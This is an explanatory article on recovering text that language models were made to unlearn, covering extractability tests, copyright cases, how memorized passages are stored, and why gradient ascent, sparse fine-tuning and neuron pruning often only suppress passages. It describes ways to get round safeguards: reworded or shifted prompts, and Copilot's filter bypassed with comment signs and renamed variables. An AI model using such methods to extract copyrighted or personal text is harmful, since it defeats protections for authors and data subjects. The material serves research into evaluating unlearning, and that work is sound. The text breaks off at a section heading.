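# Recovering unlearned text from language models with shifted and reworded prompts

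## What it means for a model to memorize a text and to unlearn it

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, memorize some passages of their training text and can output them word for word. Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain data. Researchers often check the result by giving the model the opening of a passage and seeing whether it outputs the rest. Huang, Yang and Potts found in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) that a model can pass this check and still output parts of the passage when the prompt starts from a later line or replaces a word in the opening.

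### Tokens and the extractability test

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in a copyright suit brought by book authors, gives the example of "drink red wine with", after which a model might give "chicken" a probability of 35% and "beef" 20%. During training, software compares these probabilities with the token that follows in the training text and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. To generate text, the program picks a token, appends it to the prompt and repeats the computation.

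Greedy decoding means always picking the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same output every time. The probability of a whole continuation y₁ … y_L after a prefix p is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(y₁ … y_L | p) = P(y₁ | p) × P(y₂ | p, y₁) × … × P(y_L | p, y₁ … y_{L−1})

Greedy decoding hides most of this information. As Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues note in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026), it gives one continuation a probability of 1 and every other continuation a probability of 0. If a model assigns each of 50 tokens a probability of 0.9, the whole continuation has a probability of only about 0.5%, yet greedy decoding outputs it every time. The reverse also happens: a single token that slips from first place to second changes the output, even if the passage as a whole is almost as probable as before. (Probabilistic extraction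 measures the product itself instead of checking one output.)

The standard test of memorization uses greedy decoding. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) call a string extractable with K tokens of context if the model outputs it when given a K-token prefix that directly precedes it in the training data. In their example, the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789", and if the model completes "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable with four words of context. Their experiments used continuations of 50 tokens, about 25 words, and required every token to match. For a graded result, researchers can measure the exact match length, which is the number of tokens that match before the first mismatch.

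A match of that length is good evidence of memorization, though a model can also complete some text because it is predictable. Carlini and colleagues tested the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model on a set weighted towards text that appears many times in its training data, and it completed 40% of the examples. A GPT-2 model of similar size, trained on a different dataset, completed about 6%, mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. Short continuations are much less reliable evidence. When Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B on 10-token continuations from Wikipedia, it reproduced text from outside its training data about 24% as often as text from inside it.

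A failed test is much weaker evidence. It does not show that the model never saw the text, because the amount of memorized text that comes out depends heavily on the prompt. Carlini and colleagues could extract 33% of their sequences from a 6-billion-parameter model with 50 tokens of context, and 65% from the same model with 450 tokens. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) reports an earlier example, in which GPT-2 correctly produced the first 25 digits of pi when given "3.14159" and the first 799 when given "pi is 3.14159". Anyone who had tried only the bare number would have underestimated what the model held by a factor of about thirty. Cooper and colleagues therefore distinguish memorization, which is information about a text in the model, from extraction, which is getting that text out with a prompt.

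### Copyright and personal data

Much of the demand for removal comes from copyright. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 over the use of its articles in AI products. Exhibit J of its complaint, a 127-page document (The New York Times, 2023), gives one hundred examples of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, reproducing the newspaper's articles. The newspaper essentially ran the extractability test. It split each article in two, gave GPT-4 the first part, and printed the output beside the real second part, with identical text in red. Some prompts were very short, such as "Until recently, Hoan Ton-That's greatest hits included", for an article on the facial recognition company Clearview AI. GPT-4 continued this prompt with more than 80 words exactly as the newspaper had printed them.

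Other outputs in the exhibit are close copies with small differences. When reproducing an article about giant hornets, GPT-4 matched the original for 20 words and then wrote "isn't" where the newspaper had "is not". A strict exact-match count stops there, although the output continued for over a hundred more words with hardly another change, and readers would still recognize it as the same text.

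Judge Sidney Stein cited the exhibit of these examples in April 2025, according to IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025). OpenAI has questioned how the newspaper obtained the examples. In March 2026 it asked the court to order the plaintiffs to hand over the prompts and outputs behind the exhibit, as Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026). The examples were not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate how often the model reproduces the newspaper's text.

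OpenAI has since given its own rates in the news publishers' cases. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that its expert found 24 instances of verbatim recitation in 20 million ChatGPT conversations. The plaintiffs' experts tried to force recitation with over 250 million prompts and, by OpenAI's account, got partial text from less than 2.6% of the works at issue, on average under 4.4% of each of those works. The conversation figure shows how rarely ordinary users encounter recited articles. It is weak evidence about what the model's parameters contain, since few people paste in the opening of an old news story and ask for the rest. The figures from forced recitation are more direct evidence of what the parameters contain, though they too depend on which prompts the experts chose. The main legal question is whether training on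 copyrighted work is fair use, which Judge Stein was about to consider as of November 2026, according to Hendrix (2026) in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*.

The older motive for unlearning is to protect personal data. Researchers have extracted phone numbers and other personal details from language models, and Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have companies erase their data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) traces the field to this right. Machine learning researchers often read Article 17 as covering trained models as well as stored data, though this is disputed. Deleting a whole model at one person's request would be extreme, so they looked for ways to remove only that person's contribution.

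### What unlearning aims at

An unlearning method uses a forget set, which holds what the method should remove, and a retain set, which holds examples on which the model should behave as before. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng et al., 2024) is a widely used benchmark built from 200 invented authors, each with 20 questions and answers. In its smallest version, the forget set covers two authors, or 40 question-and-answer pairs, and the retain set covers the other 198. For a memorized passage, the forget set is the passage itself. Without a retain set, a method could succeed trivially by making the model output only noise.

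Maini and colleagues describe the ideal result of unlearning as a model that behaves as if it had never trained on the forget data. The surest way to get one is to delete the data and retrain from the beginning, which researchers often call the "gold standard". Retraining a large model is usually too expensive, which is why cheaper methods exist. Retraining also doesn't guarantee that the model can't produce the deleted information. A model that never saw a particular phone number can still produce it, because it has learned what phone numbers look like. The developer also has to decide which data to delete. In its filing in the authors' case, OpenAI attributes memorization largely to passages that recur across many sources, such as book reviews. If a developer deletes a book but keeps its reviews, the retrained model may still recite the book's best-known lines.

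Retraining a model without a passage defines what it means to remove that passage. If the passage has been removed from a model, no prompt should extract more of it than the same prompt would from a model that never saw it.

### Blocking, suppression and removal

Suppose someone types the first lines of an article and the chatbot does not continue them. From the outside there is no telling why.

The company may have put a filter around the model, which leaves the parameters unchanged. OpenAI describes one that checks ChatGPT's outputs, as they are generated, against a list of sequences that internal tests had shown the model was prone to recite. A court has treated the difference a filter makes as worth examining. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million outputs from before it introduced a filter, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI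 President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

The developer may instead have used suppression, which means training the model further so that it no longer produces the continuation after certain prompts. This training changes the parameters, so a copy of the model keeps the change, whereas a copy taken without its filter has no protection. But the information may remain in the parameters and come out under a prompt that the extra training did not cover. Bogen and colleagues count both filters and this kind of training as "output suppression". They observe that most unlearning methods for generative AI fall into this category, because they make unwanted text less likely but do not guarantee that the model cannot produce it.

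Removal leaves nothing from which anyone could recover the passage. Retraining the model without any copy of the text guarantees this. Methods that use less compute need evidence that they removed the passage. The model's failure to produce it after one prompt is not enough, because a filter or a suppressed continuation could have the same result.

### A filter that stopped only exact copies

Small changes to a prompt can get around blocking, a well-documented failure that bears on unlearning too. In 2022, GitHub's code-completion assistant, Copilot, offered a setting to block suggestions that matched public code. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models*, found this setting easy to bypass. Copilot refused to complete a famous function from the video game Quake when they gave it the original opening. When they put a comment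 sign in front of each line, it wrote out the whole function as comments. When they changed the variable names to French, it reproduced the function with French names.

Copilot's filter was secret, so Ippolito and colleagues built their own, MemFree, to study the problem in controlled experiments. MemFree checks whether each token the model proposes would complete a run of ten tokens found in the training data. If so, it sets the token's probability to zero and the model picks another. Searching hundreds of gigabytes of text for every run would be too slow, so MemFree stores the runs in a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that sometimes flags a run it does not contain but never misses one that it does. In the experiments, the filter held the ten-token runs that occurred at least ten times in the Pile, a public dataset of 825 gigabytes. The guarantee against exact copying therefore covers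 only those runs.

The team tested four GPT-Neo models, with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, on passages from the Pile. Prompts and continuations were each 50 tokens long, and the models used greedy decoding. To catch near copies, the team used BLEU, which measures the overlap of short word sequences between two texts and gives identical texts a score of 1. MemFree clearly lowered the similarity to the true continuation, especially for passages with many duplicates in the training data. But the average score stayed around 0.6 at every model size, so the outputs still shared much of their wording with the true continuations even though the filter had blocked everything it was designed to block.

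MemFree may need to change only one token after every ten. The model puts in a misspelling, a different punctuation mark or "&" instead of "and", but the text so far still resembles the training passage so closely that the next memorized token is again the most probable one.

Ippolito and colleagues also reran the extractability test without any filter and counted an output as memorized if its score was above 0.75. In the worst case, this doubled the count from exact matching. They chose the threshold by looking at examples, and they warn that it may overcount or undercount. Many of the near copies that got past MemFree were lists of numbers, which a newspaper would be unlikely to sue over. The finding that near copies get through does not depend on the threshold, though, and the Copilot examples show it without any score.

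In a further test, they prompted GPT-3 and Google's PaLM with 100 words from documents such as famous speeches and software licences, after doubling every space or changing all the letters to lower case or capitals. The models often continued with the memorized text anyway, though least often when the prompt was in capitals. An altered prompt can therefore still trigger a memorized passage. Huang and colleagues later found that this triggering depends more on abstract features of the prompt than on its exact words.

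Unlearning is more ambitious than filtering because it changes the parameters that produce the text. However, the usual check on unlearning is narrow in much the same way as MemFree, which looked for one exact wording in the output. The check tries one exact wording in the input, often the same prefix that the developer used to unlearn the passage. Even if that prompt no longer works, the model may still produce the text from a different one.

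## How a memorized passage is stored and what triggers it

Whether a different prompt can recover the text depends on how the model stores it. Huang and colleagues argue that a model rebuilds a memorized passage partly from its general knowledge of language, and that many different prompts can trigger this. If they are right, a developer can't reliably remove the passage by erasing a small group of parameters or blocking one string of words. In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, however, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) found signs of a more local mechanism.

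Both teams studied transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers, called the token's state, which it updates in a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's state separately. The model computes the probabilities for the next token from the last token's final state.

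### Training with and without the passage

Huang and colleagues trained two nearly identical models to compare what a model writes with and without training on a passage. They used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers released the training data in its original order, along with checkpoints (copies of the models from different stages of training). Starting from one checkpoint, they trained a control model on the data that came next. They trained a treatment model on the same data, but replaced part of it with a new passage at regular intervals. If only the treatment model can continue the passage, it must have learned the passage from these insertions.

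The new passages were 100 texts of 256 tokens each, from Wikipedia, BBC News, GitHub, scientific papers and novels. All came out after the cutoff date of the Pile, Pythia's training dataset, and the team checked that none shared a run of more than 50 characters with it. To measure memorization, they prompted the models with stretches of 8 to 64 tokens from throughout a passage and recorded the longest correct continuation. This detects memorized text that a single fixed prefix would miss.

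A passage had to appear repeatedly before a model memorized much of it. When a passage occurred in only one batch of 128 examples, the 6.9-billion-parameter model could reproduce at most about 12 tokens of it. The model memorized more with batches of 8 or 32. Pythia's original training used batches of 1,024, which would probably reduce memorization further. If a model of this size can recite a long passage, the passage probably appeared in its training data many times, or is predictable enough for the model to produce without memorizing it.

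### Better models memorize more

The team inserted passages after 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000 training steps in models of 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters, to separate the effect of a model's quality from that of its size. Later checkpoints memorized longer stretches. The larger model memorized more than the smaller one, even though it trained on each passage 20 times and the smaller one trained on each 40 times.

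They then repeated the experiment with the tokens of each passage in random order. The models generally memorized less of the shuffled text, except for the 10,000-step checkpoint of the larger model. A likely reason is that a model can already predict much of an ordinary text, so it has less to store. If models stored each passage under a unique label, shuffled text should have been easy to memorize, because its odd combinations of tokens would make excellent labels.

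Knowledge of language can't be the whole explanation, though, because later checkpoints were also better at memorizing the shuffled passages, where grammar is little help. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) removed language altogether by training small transformers on random sequences of 100 zeros and ones. The models memorized faster as training went on. When the team replaced all the sequences with new ones, accuracy fell to chance but recovered much faster than it had risen the first time. The largest single-layer model memorized some of the new sequences after one exposure. This doesn't contradict the finding that long passages need repetition, because a hundred random bits hold only about as much information as six or seven tokens picked at random from a vocabulary of 50,000. Later checkpoints may therefore memorize more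 both because they know more about language and because training has made them better at storing sequences of any kind.

### Which tokens depend on the prompt

Huang and colleagues next used interchange interventions to test which parts of a prompt the model's recitation depends on. They ran the treatment model on a prompt that triggers a memorized passage, and separately on a random text. Then they replaced the state of one token at one layer in the first run with the state from the same place in the second. If the model no longer produced the memorized token, that token depended on the original state. They repeated this for every prompt token at every layer.

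Let p_l be the share of swaps at location l after which the model still outputs the memorized token. Huang and colleagues define the dependency score of the t-th token of the continuation as

d_t = 1 − max p_l

with the maximum taken over all locations in the prompt. A score of 1 means that the token depends strongly on the prompt, and 0 means that it doesn't depend on it at all. The formula seems to contain a slip. Read literally, it picks the swap that did the least harm, so a token would score close to 0 whenever a single location in the prompt was irrelevant to it. But the team also notes that the first token of the continuation always scores 1, because replacing the final state of the last prompt token always affects it. That is only true if the score uses the most harmful swap, which means the minimum of p_l.

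Many memorized tokens did not depend on the prompt, and the share that depended on it shrank as the continuation went on. The others depended on text that the model had just generated, often following the grammar. For example, a closing bracket depended on the opening one, and an object on its verb. The team's post on the Stanford AI Lab blog illustrates this with the first sentence of the first Harry Potter novel, which ends "perfectly normal, thank you very much". The word "thank" depends on the name "Dursley" near the start of the sentence, while "much" depends only on "thank" and "very".

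The tokens that did depend on the prompt mostly relied on states from the middle layers. In the first layers, a token's state still largely reflects the word itself. By the middle layers, it also reflects context and represents something more abstract, such as a character from Harry Potter, so a different word that leads to a similar state can have the same effect. The same pattern appeared in 50 passages that the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model had memorized in its original training.

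The method can miss triggers because it replaces only one state at a time. If two words in the prompt each give the model enough to go on, replacing either one changes nothing, and the memorized token seems independent of both. A low score therefore doesn't prove that the prompt is irrelevant. Such redundancy would also give a passage many triggers, since the model could lose one clue and still use another. There is direct evidence that prompts often contain more than the model needs. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, looked for the shortest prompt that still produced a memorized continuation. In the Pythia models and the StarCoder models, which write computer code, less than half of the original 32-token prefix was often enough.

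### Moving states from one model to the other

In a further test, Huang and colleagues gave both models a trigger prompt, copied states from the treatment model into the control model, and checked whether the control model then produced the memorized text. They used the 160-million-parameter models and about 2,000 memorized tokens, leaving out those the control model could already predict.

Copying the last layer's states into the control model made it produce the next memorized token about 85% of the time, which shows that the two models' states are compatible. But copying states at any one layer almost never made the control model produce four memorized tokens in a row. No single layer's states for the prompt seem to contain the whole passage, so the model has to compute it as it generates the text.

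The team also wanted to know whether the treatment model had developed special components for reciting. They compared three versions of the transplant for each component, such as the MLP in a given layer. One version left that component's input and output alone and copied only the states around it. Another also copied the component's input, so that the control model's own MLP did the computing. The last copied the treatment model's output for that MLP. If these versions produce the memorized token in shares p_none, p_in and p_out of cases, then

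R = (p_in − p_none) / (p_out − p_none)

is the part of the benefit that survives when the control model does the computing. Suppose the shares are 10%, 35% and 50%. Copying the output then adds 40 percentage points and copying the input adds 25, so R is about 63%.

In most layers R was above 50%, meaning that more than half of the transplants that worked still worked with components that had never trained on the passage. R fell to around 30% for the MLPs in layers 1 and 3 and the attention heads in layers 1 and 4 (counting from 0). These components probably store some of the memorized information, but even they share a good deal with the control model.

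This is limited evidence because the two models started from the same checkpoint and trained on almost the same data, so their components were likely to be similar. The control model could also recite the passage only when given a state that the treatment model had already computed. Still, the experiment shows that the differences between the models are small and that no single layer accounts for all of them. A developer who tries to remove the passage must therefore change components that the model also uses for everything else.

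### Ten prompts that work and three that do not

If abstract states trigger a passage, a prompt with different words but a similar meaning should also work. Huang and colleagues tested this on the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model with the same Harry Potter sentence. The original prompt introduces "Mr and Mrs Dursley, of number four, Privet Drive", who "were proud to say that they were", and the memorized continuation is "perfectly normal, thank you very much". Ten of the thirteen altered openings still produced it.

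| Change to the opening | What the model wrote next |
|---|---|
| "Mrs and Mr Dursley" | memorized text |
| "The Dursley family" | memorized text |
| "#4" for "number four" | memorized text |
| "number ten" for "number four" | memorized text |
| no house number | memorized text |
| "Oak Street" for "Privet Drive" | memorized text |
| "Mr and Mrs Slytherin", at number twenty-one | memorized text |
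| "Mr and Mrs Weasley", "residing at four Privet Drive" | memorized text |
| "residing at four Privet Drive", "delighted to assert" | memorized text |
| "The Dursley family", "pleased to declare" | memorized text |
| "Mr and Mrs Kingsley" | "the proud parents of a bouncing baby boy" |
| "Mr and Mrs Weasley" | "expecting their first child" |
| "glad" for "proud" | "only too delighted to have the young man staying with them" |

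No single word in the opening is essential. The surname, street, house number and verb can each be changed. But a prompt's similarity to the original poorly predicts whether it will work. A prompt that replaced the Dursleys with the Weasleys failed when it kept the exact address but worked when the address was also reworded. Replacing "proud" with "glad" made the prompt fail, but prompts with "delighted to assert" and "pleased to declare" still worked.

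These examples come from one very famous sentence, so they can't show how often such changes work in general. But Huang and colleagues report that words with a related meaning are more likely than random words to preserve the trigger.

### Evidence for a local mechanism

Stoehr and colleagues examined the internal parts of GPT-Neo 125M, a small model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, also trained on the Pile. From 13,450 passages of 100 tokens, they selected 442 whose second half the model reproduced perfectly when given the first. They compared these with 12,422 passages on which it matched at most ten tokens.

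The main tool was the gradient, which measures how much a small change in each parameter would alter the probability of the passage. Gradients were smaller overall for memorized passages, because the model already predicted them well, but the lower layers accounted for a larger share of the gradient than in other passages. (The paper is inconsistent about this, since one caption describes the lower-layer gradients as smaller for memorized text and the abstract describes them as larger.) When the team looked for parameters that would make memorized passages less likely without affecting the others, attention head 2 in layer 1 stood out.

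This head attends most to rare words. The correlation between a token's frequency in the dataset and the attention it received from the head was −0.97. Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model may use a passage's rare words to identify and retrieve it.

They also tested prompts directly by replacing one token at a time with a random one. In a notice inviting readers to sign up for a newsletter, changing the word "email" reduced the exact match length by 45 tokens out of 50, even though the word was about 20 tokens before the end of the prompt. In other passages too, changing one distinctive word early in the prompt could eliminate nearly the whole match.

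But the exact match length can exaggerate the damage, as it did with the article about giant hornets. One memorized passage, addressed to readers of the magazine The Nation, includes the phrase "three actions in your inbox every week". After a change to the prompt, the model wrote "03 in your inbox every week", so the exact match length was zero even though the model then continued with the memorized text. Averaged over 50 passages, random changes also did less damage to memorized text than to the model's usual continuations of other text.

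### How far the two accounts conflict

The two sets of prompt experiments are largely consistent. Stoehr and colleagues replaced words with random tokens, which usually destroy the meaning of that part of the prompt, while Huang and colleagues mostly used words of a similar kind. If a model's recall depends on something like "a surname from Harry Potter", it will fail on a random token and often succeed on "Slytherin". Both teams also found that rare words matter, although Huang and colleagues saw this mainly in passages without much grammatical structure. Huang and colleagues found the largest differences between their two models in lower-layer components, where Stoehr and colleagues had found the strongest signs of memorization.

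Stoehr and colleagues describe memorization as spread across many layers and components, with this head as the most conspicuous. When they swapped states between prompts, as Huang and colleagues later did, other components stood out.

Researchers disagree mainly about whether a memorized passage can be removed without harming the model. Stoehr and colleagues stopped a model from reciting passages by adjusting only the 0.1% of parameters with the largest gradients, which disturbed its other outputs less than adjusting all of them. This result is encouraging for removal, but Huang and colleagues expect such attempts either to leave the text recoverable or to damage the model, because the components used to recite memorized text also support its general language ability.

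Later studies have looked at more models, and their results vary with model size. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, estimated how much each part of a Pythia model contributes to learning a memorized passage. Contributions were spread across the model but were greatest in the lower layers and the MLPs. In the 1-billion-parameter model, setting a single attention head in the first layer to zero left only 6 of 64 memorized passages extractable. It also made the model worse on other text, where the typical probability of the correct next token fell by about a fifth. The same search found no such head in models with 1.4 billion parameters or more. A single critical head may therefore be a feature of small models, including the one that Stoehr and colleagues studied.

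Chen and colleagues disabled attention heads one at a time in models from six families, with up to 32 billion parameters. They ranked the heads by how much disabling them affected each kind of memorized text, such as code or legal documents. About 1.4% of heads in OLMo 3 32B were in the top fifth for every kind of text, while no heads in Pythia 12B were. The heads that mattered for many kinds of text were mostly in the early and middle layers, but their distribution differed between families, so a method that targets certain heads in one family can't simply target the same positions in another.

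Other evidence suggests that storage is spread more widely. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, switched off heads that a model did not need for a standard language test. Switching off 729 of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads cut the number of passages it could recite from a 32-token prompt from 5,540 to 473 and slightly improved its score on that test. When they used a different language test, they removed a different set of heads, and recitation again fell substantially. If the passages depended on a few particular heads, it would be surprising for both removals to reduce recitation so much. However, many kinds of interference could stop a model from reciting 32 tokens without an error. Removing the same number of heads at random had a similar effect on recitation but also ruined the model's general performance.

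The type of passage may also matter. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) contrasts the work on lower layers with a study that reduced recitation by switching off attention in the highest layers. It attributes the difference to different forms of memorization.

### A small trigger and scattered storage

One way to reconcile these findings is to separate the mechanism that starts a recitation from the information it retrieves. Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, looked for this distinction in GPT-Neo 125M. They shortened the prompts of memorized Wikipedia passages until the model stopped reciting, to find the point where a single token determined whether it recited. Then they searched for the smallest set of connections between components that could explain the model's output at that point.

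Researchers found 141 connections, 0.4% of the total, that governed whether the model started reciting. Disrupting them also stopped recitations already under way, and the model's accuracy on memorized tokens fell from 97% to 12%. A separate set of only 14 connections could keep a recitation going but was much less able to control whether one began. The team hypothesizes that a compact, easily disrupted trigger gives access to text that is stored across the model and hard to change. Disrupting the same 141 connections also stopped the model from reciting computer code, emails and web pages. This worked when the team swapped in states from carefully matched prompts, but results were poor when they used zeros or averages. They tested only one small model.

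Experiments that separate attention from the MLPs give some support for this. When Huang and colleagues froze Pythia's attention heads and trained only the MLPs, the model could still memorize about 40 tokens of a passage that appeared once in every 10,000 examples, around 80% of what it memorized when the whole model was trained. When the passage appeared a fifth as often, training the MLPs alone was not enough. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on one set of their random sequences and then on another, until it had forgotten the first. When they restored the old MLPs but kept the new attention heads, the model recalled some of the first set. The attention heads seem to have identified which sequence the model was reading, and the MLPs supplied what came next.

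A model's internal activity also changes while it reproduces memorized text. Slonski (2024), in *Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models*, found a single neuron in Pythia 1B that distinguished memorized tokens from others with 99% accuracy. Such a neuron can show when the model is reproducing memorized text, but it may not store any of that text.

If the trigger and the storage are separate, disabling the trigger could stop a model from reciting a passage in the usual test while the passage stays in its parameters. Lasy and colleagues recommend targeting the trigger because it is easier to change, but that would then suppress the passage rather than remove it. The same doubt applies to the most precise intervention so far, in which Eichin and colleagues stopped Pythia 1B from reciting their 64 passages by setting about 0.002% of its internal parameters to zero, with little effect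 on other text. They checked the result with the original 32-token prefixes, so the model may have lost the passages or only the ability to recite them from those prompts.

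## How unlearning lowers the chance of a passage

Huang and colleagues used altered prompts to test three unlearning methods. Gradient ascent and sparse fine-tuning reverse the usual training objective to make a memorized passage less probable. Neuron pruning estimates which few components the model most needs to recite the passage and switches them off. All three methods use one prefix and the continuation that follows it to target the passage.

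### Gradient ascent

Ordinary training lowers a number called the loss, which is high when the model gives the actual next tokens a low probability. For a prefix p and a continuation of 50 tokens, the loss is

L(θ) = −(1/50) × [log P(y₁ | p) + log P(y₂ | p, y₁) + … + log P(y₅₀ | p, y₁ … y₄₉)]

where θ stands for the model's parameters. Each training step moves the parameters in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Gradient ascent moves them the other way. Bărbulescu and Triantafillou (2024), in *To Each (Textual Sequence) Its Own*, describe it as a common method for unlearning both images and text.

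Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, because the loss can rise without limit, and it speeds up as it goes. A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. Gradient ascent lowers the memorized token's score in proportion to 1 − P, where P is that token's current probability. This factor is only 0.02 for a token at 98%, but 0.99 for a token at 1%. A well-memorized passage therefore barely changes at first, and later the method acts most strongly on tokens that the model has already stopped predicting. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) notes that the whole model deteriorates if training goes on too long.

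Stoehr and colleagues added a term to limit this damage. Their contrastive objective is

C(θ) = −L(θ; memorized passage) + KL(θ, θ₀; other passages)

and training makes C as small as possible. The first term is the loss on the memorized continuation with its sign reversed, so reducing it makes the continuation less probable. In the second term, θ₀ stands for the original model's parameters, which stay fixed. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities differ from the original model's. It is zero when they are identical. The team computed it on randomly chosen passages that the model had not memorized, which serve as a retain set.

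The KL term has no effect on the first step, because the two models are still the same. After that, it penalizes only changes that affect the model's predictions on the sampled passages.

Stoehr and colleagues also tried to replace memorized passages. They changed a word in the prefix, recorded what the model wrote instead of the memorized text, and trained the model to write that alternative after the original prefix. This was harder than making the memorized text less probable.

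### Sparse fine-tuning

Sparse fine-tuning uses the same objective but changes far fewer parameters. Stoehr and colleagues computed the gradient of C for every parameter and trained only the 0.1% with the largest absolute gradients, roughly 100,000 parameters in GPT-Neo 125M. They trained the same parameters in all ten steps.

The choice of parameters matters, since training a random 0.1% did not work. But the description suggests that the team selected the parameters before any training. If so, the KL term did not affect the choice, and the method would have picked the parameters with the most effect on the memorized passage, whether or not other text also depended on them.

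### Neuron pruning

Neuron pruning, from *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (Chang, Thomason and Jia, 2023), switches off neurons in a transformer's MLPs. Each neuron has an activation, a number that depends on the text so far. The neuron multiplies a fixed list of numbers by its activation and adds the result to the MLP's output, so switching it off removes that contribution.

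To find the neurons that matter for a passage, Chang and colleagues give each one a mask value, which multiplies its activation. They freeze the model's own parameters and train only the mask values to minimize

L(mask; memorized passage) + λ × (penalty for neurons left on)

This loss has its normal sign, so training pushes the model to keep reciting the passage while the penalty turns neurons down. The neurons with the highest mask values at the end are the most important for reciting the passage. The researchers then switch these neurons off and restore all the others.

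Chang and colleagues switched off selected neurons, then gave the model the true text up to each point in a passage and checked whether it predicted the next token. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, switching off the 0.5% of neurons chosen by their most effective method reduced accuracy by 58 percentage points on the target passage and by 15 points on other memorized passages. Switching off the same number at random reduced accuracy on the target by 0.2 points. In GPT-2 XL, the other passages affected were often related to the target. For example, removing one postal address damaged others. The method also found a small set of neurons that GPT-2 XL used for both the order of the zodiac signs and the order of the planets. Either the method is imprecise or the model stores related passages in the same neurons, in which case no choice of neurons could remove just one of them.

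### Results with the original prompt

Huang and colleagues compared the methods on GPT-Neo 125M, using 90 memorized passages. Before unlearning, the model recited each passage's 50-token continuation in full when given its 50-token prefix. They ran gradient ascent and sparse fine-tuning for ten steps with code from Stoehr and colleagues, so "gradient ascent" here apparently means training all the weights with the contrastive objective. For neuron pruning, they trained the mask for 1,000 steps and switched off 0.1% of neurons, or about three per layer.

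They then gave each model the original prompt, the same prefix that they had used for unlearning.

| Method | What it changes | Average exact match afterwards (out of 50 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | all trainable weights | 19 |
| Sparse fine-tuning | 0.1% of weights | 23 |
| Neuron pruning | 0.1% of neurons | 4 |

Gradient ascent and sparse fine-tuning did not fully suppress the text even under this prompt. After either method, the model still recited 22% of the passages in full. Those passages account for 11 tokens of the average, so the others must have matched for only about 13 tokens each. Later recoveries from these two models therefore include some text that was never hidden, and should be compared with 19 and 23 tokens rather than zero. The scores also depend on the settings, and more steps would probably have suppressed more of the text but done more damage to the rest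 of the model.

Such uneven results are common with gradient ascent. Bărbulescu and Triantafillou applied it to 32 passages of 200 tokens each, and stopped when the model's average accuracy on them was no higher than the 33% that GPT-Neo 1.3B achieves on text it has never seen. At that point, accuracy was still above 60% on five passages but had fallen below 10% on eight. They proposed training only on the passages where accuracy is still above a chosen limit, and updating that list after each round.

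In one example from Huang and colleagues, the passage contains a long, random-looking string of letters and digits that identifies a block in a blockchain. After gradient ascent, the model got the first character wrong, so the exact match length was zero. But its output included 21 consecutive characters from later in the real string, which it could hardly have guessed.

Neuron pruning also leaves the model able to predict most of each target passage, despite a much lower score. With these settings, accuracy on the passages fell by only about 25 points when the model received the true text up to each token. The model had recited these passages perfectly before pruning, so it must still have predicted about 75% of their tokens. If errors occur at random at that rate, a recitation will on average get three tokens right before its first mistake. This is close to the measured four, so the low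 score is compatible with a model that still predicts most of the passage. Some of those tokens would be predictable without memorization, but 75% is far above what GPT-Neo models achieve on ordinary unseen text.

### What the loss leaves out

Every probability in L is computed after the same prefix p. The loss has no term for the same text after a reworded prefix, or after one that starts later in the passage. Unlearning may carry over to those prompts, because the model uses the same parameters for all of them, but the loss doesn't measure whether it does. The KL term doesn't help, since it only preserves behaviour on other text. Neuron pruning has the same limitation, because it ranks neurons by how much they help the model recite the continuation after p.

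The loss does cover prompts that consist of the prefix and the first part of the continuation, because the term for each token includes the true tokens before it. However, it averages these terms, and a few tokens can dominate the average. Suppose the model gives each of the 50 tokens a probability of 98%, so the whole continuation has a probability of about 36%. If training reduces the first token's probability to one in a million and leaves the others unchanged, the continuation's probability falls to about one in 2.7 million. The model will no longer recite the passage from the original prompt, but anyone who adds the first token to the prompt will get the other 49 with greedy decoding. Gradient ascent encourages this kind of imbalance because it pushes hardest on tokens that are already improbable.

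Real passages also follow many different prefixes in the training data. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) reports that parts of the lyrics of "Never Gonna Give You Up" appear in at least 147 documents in one training corpus. Other copies were in a Python file, a newspaper report about a flash mob and a restaurant review. A developer who uses a lyrics page to unlearn the song trains against only one of the contexts in which the model may have learned it.

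### NPO, SimNPO, UNDIAL and RMU

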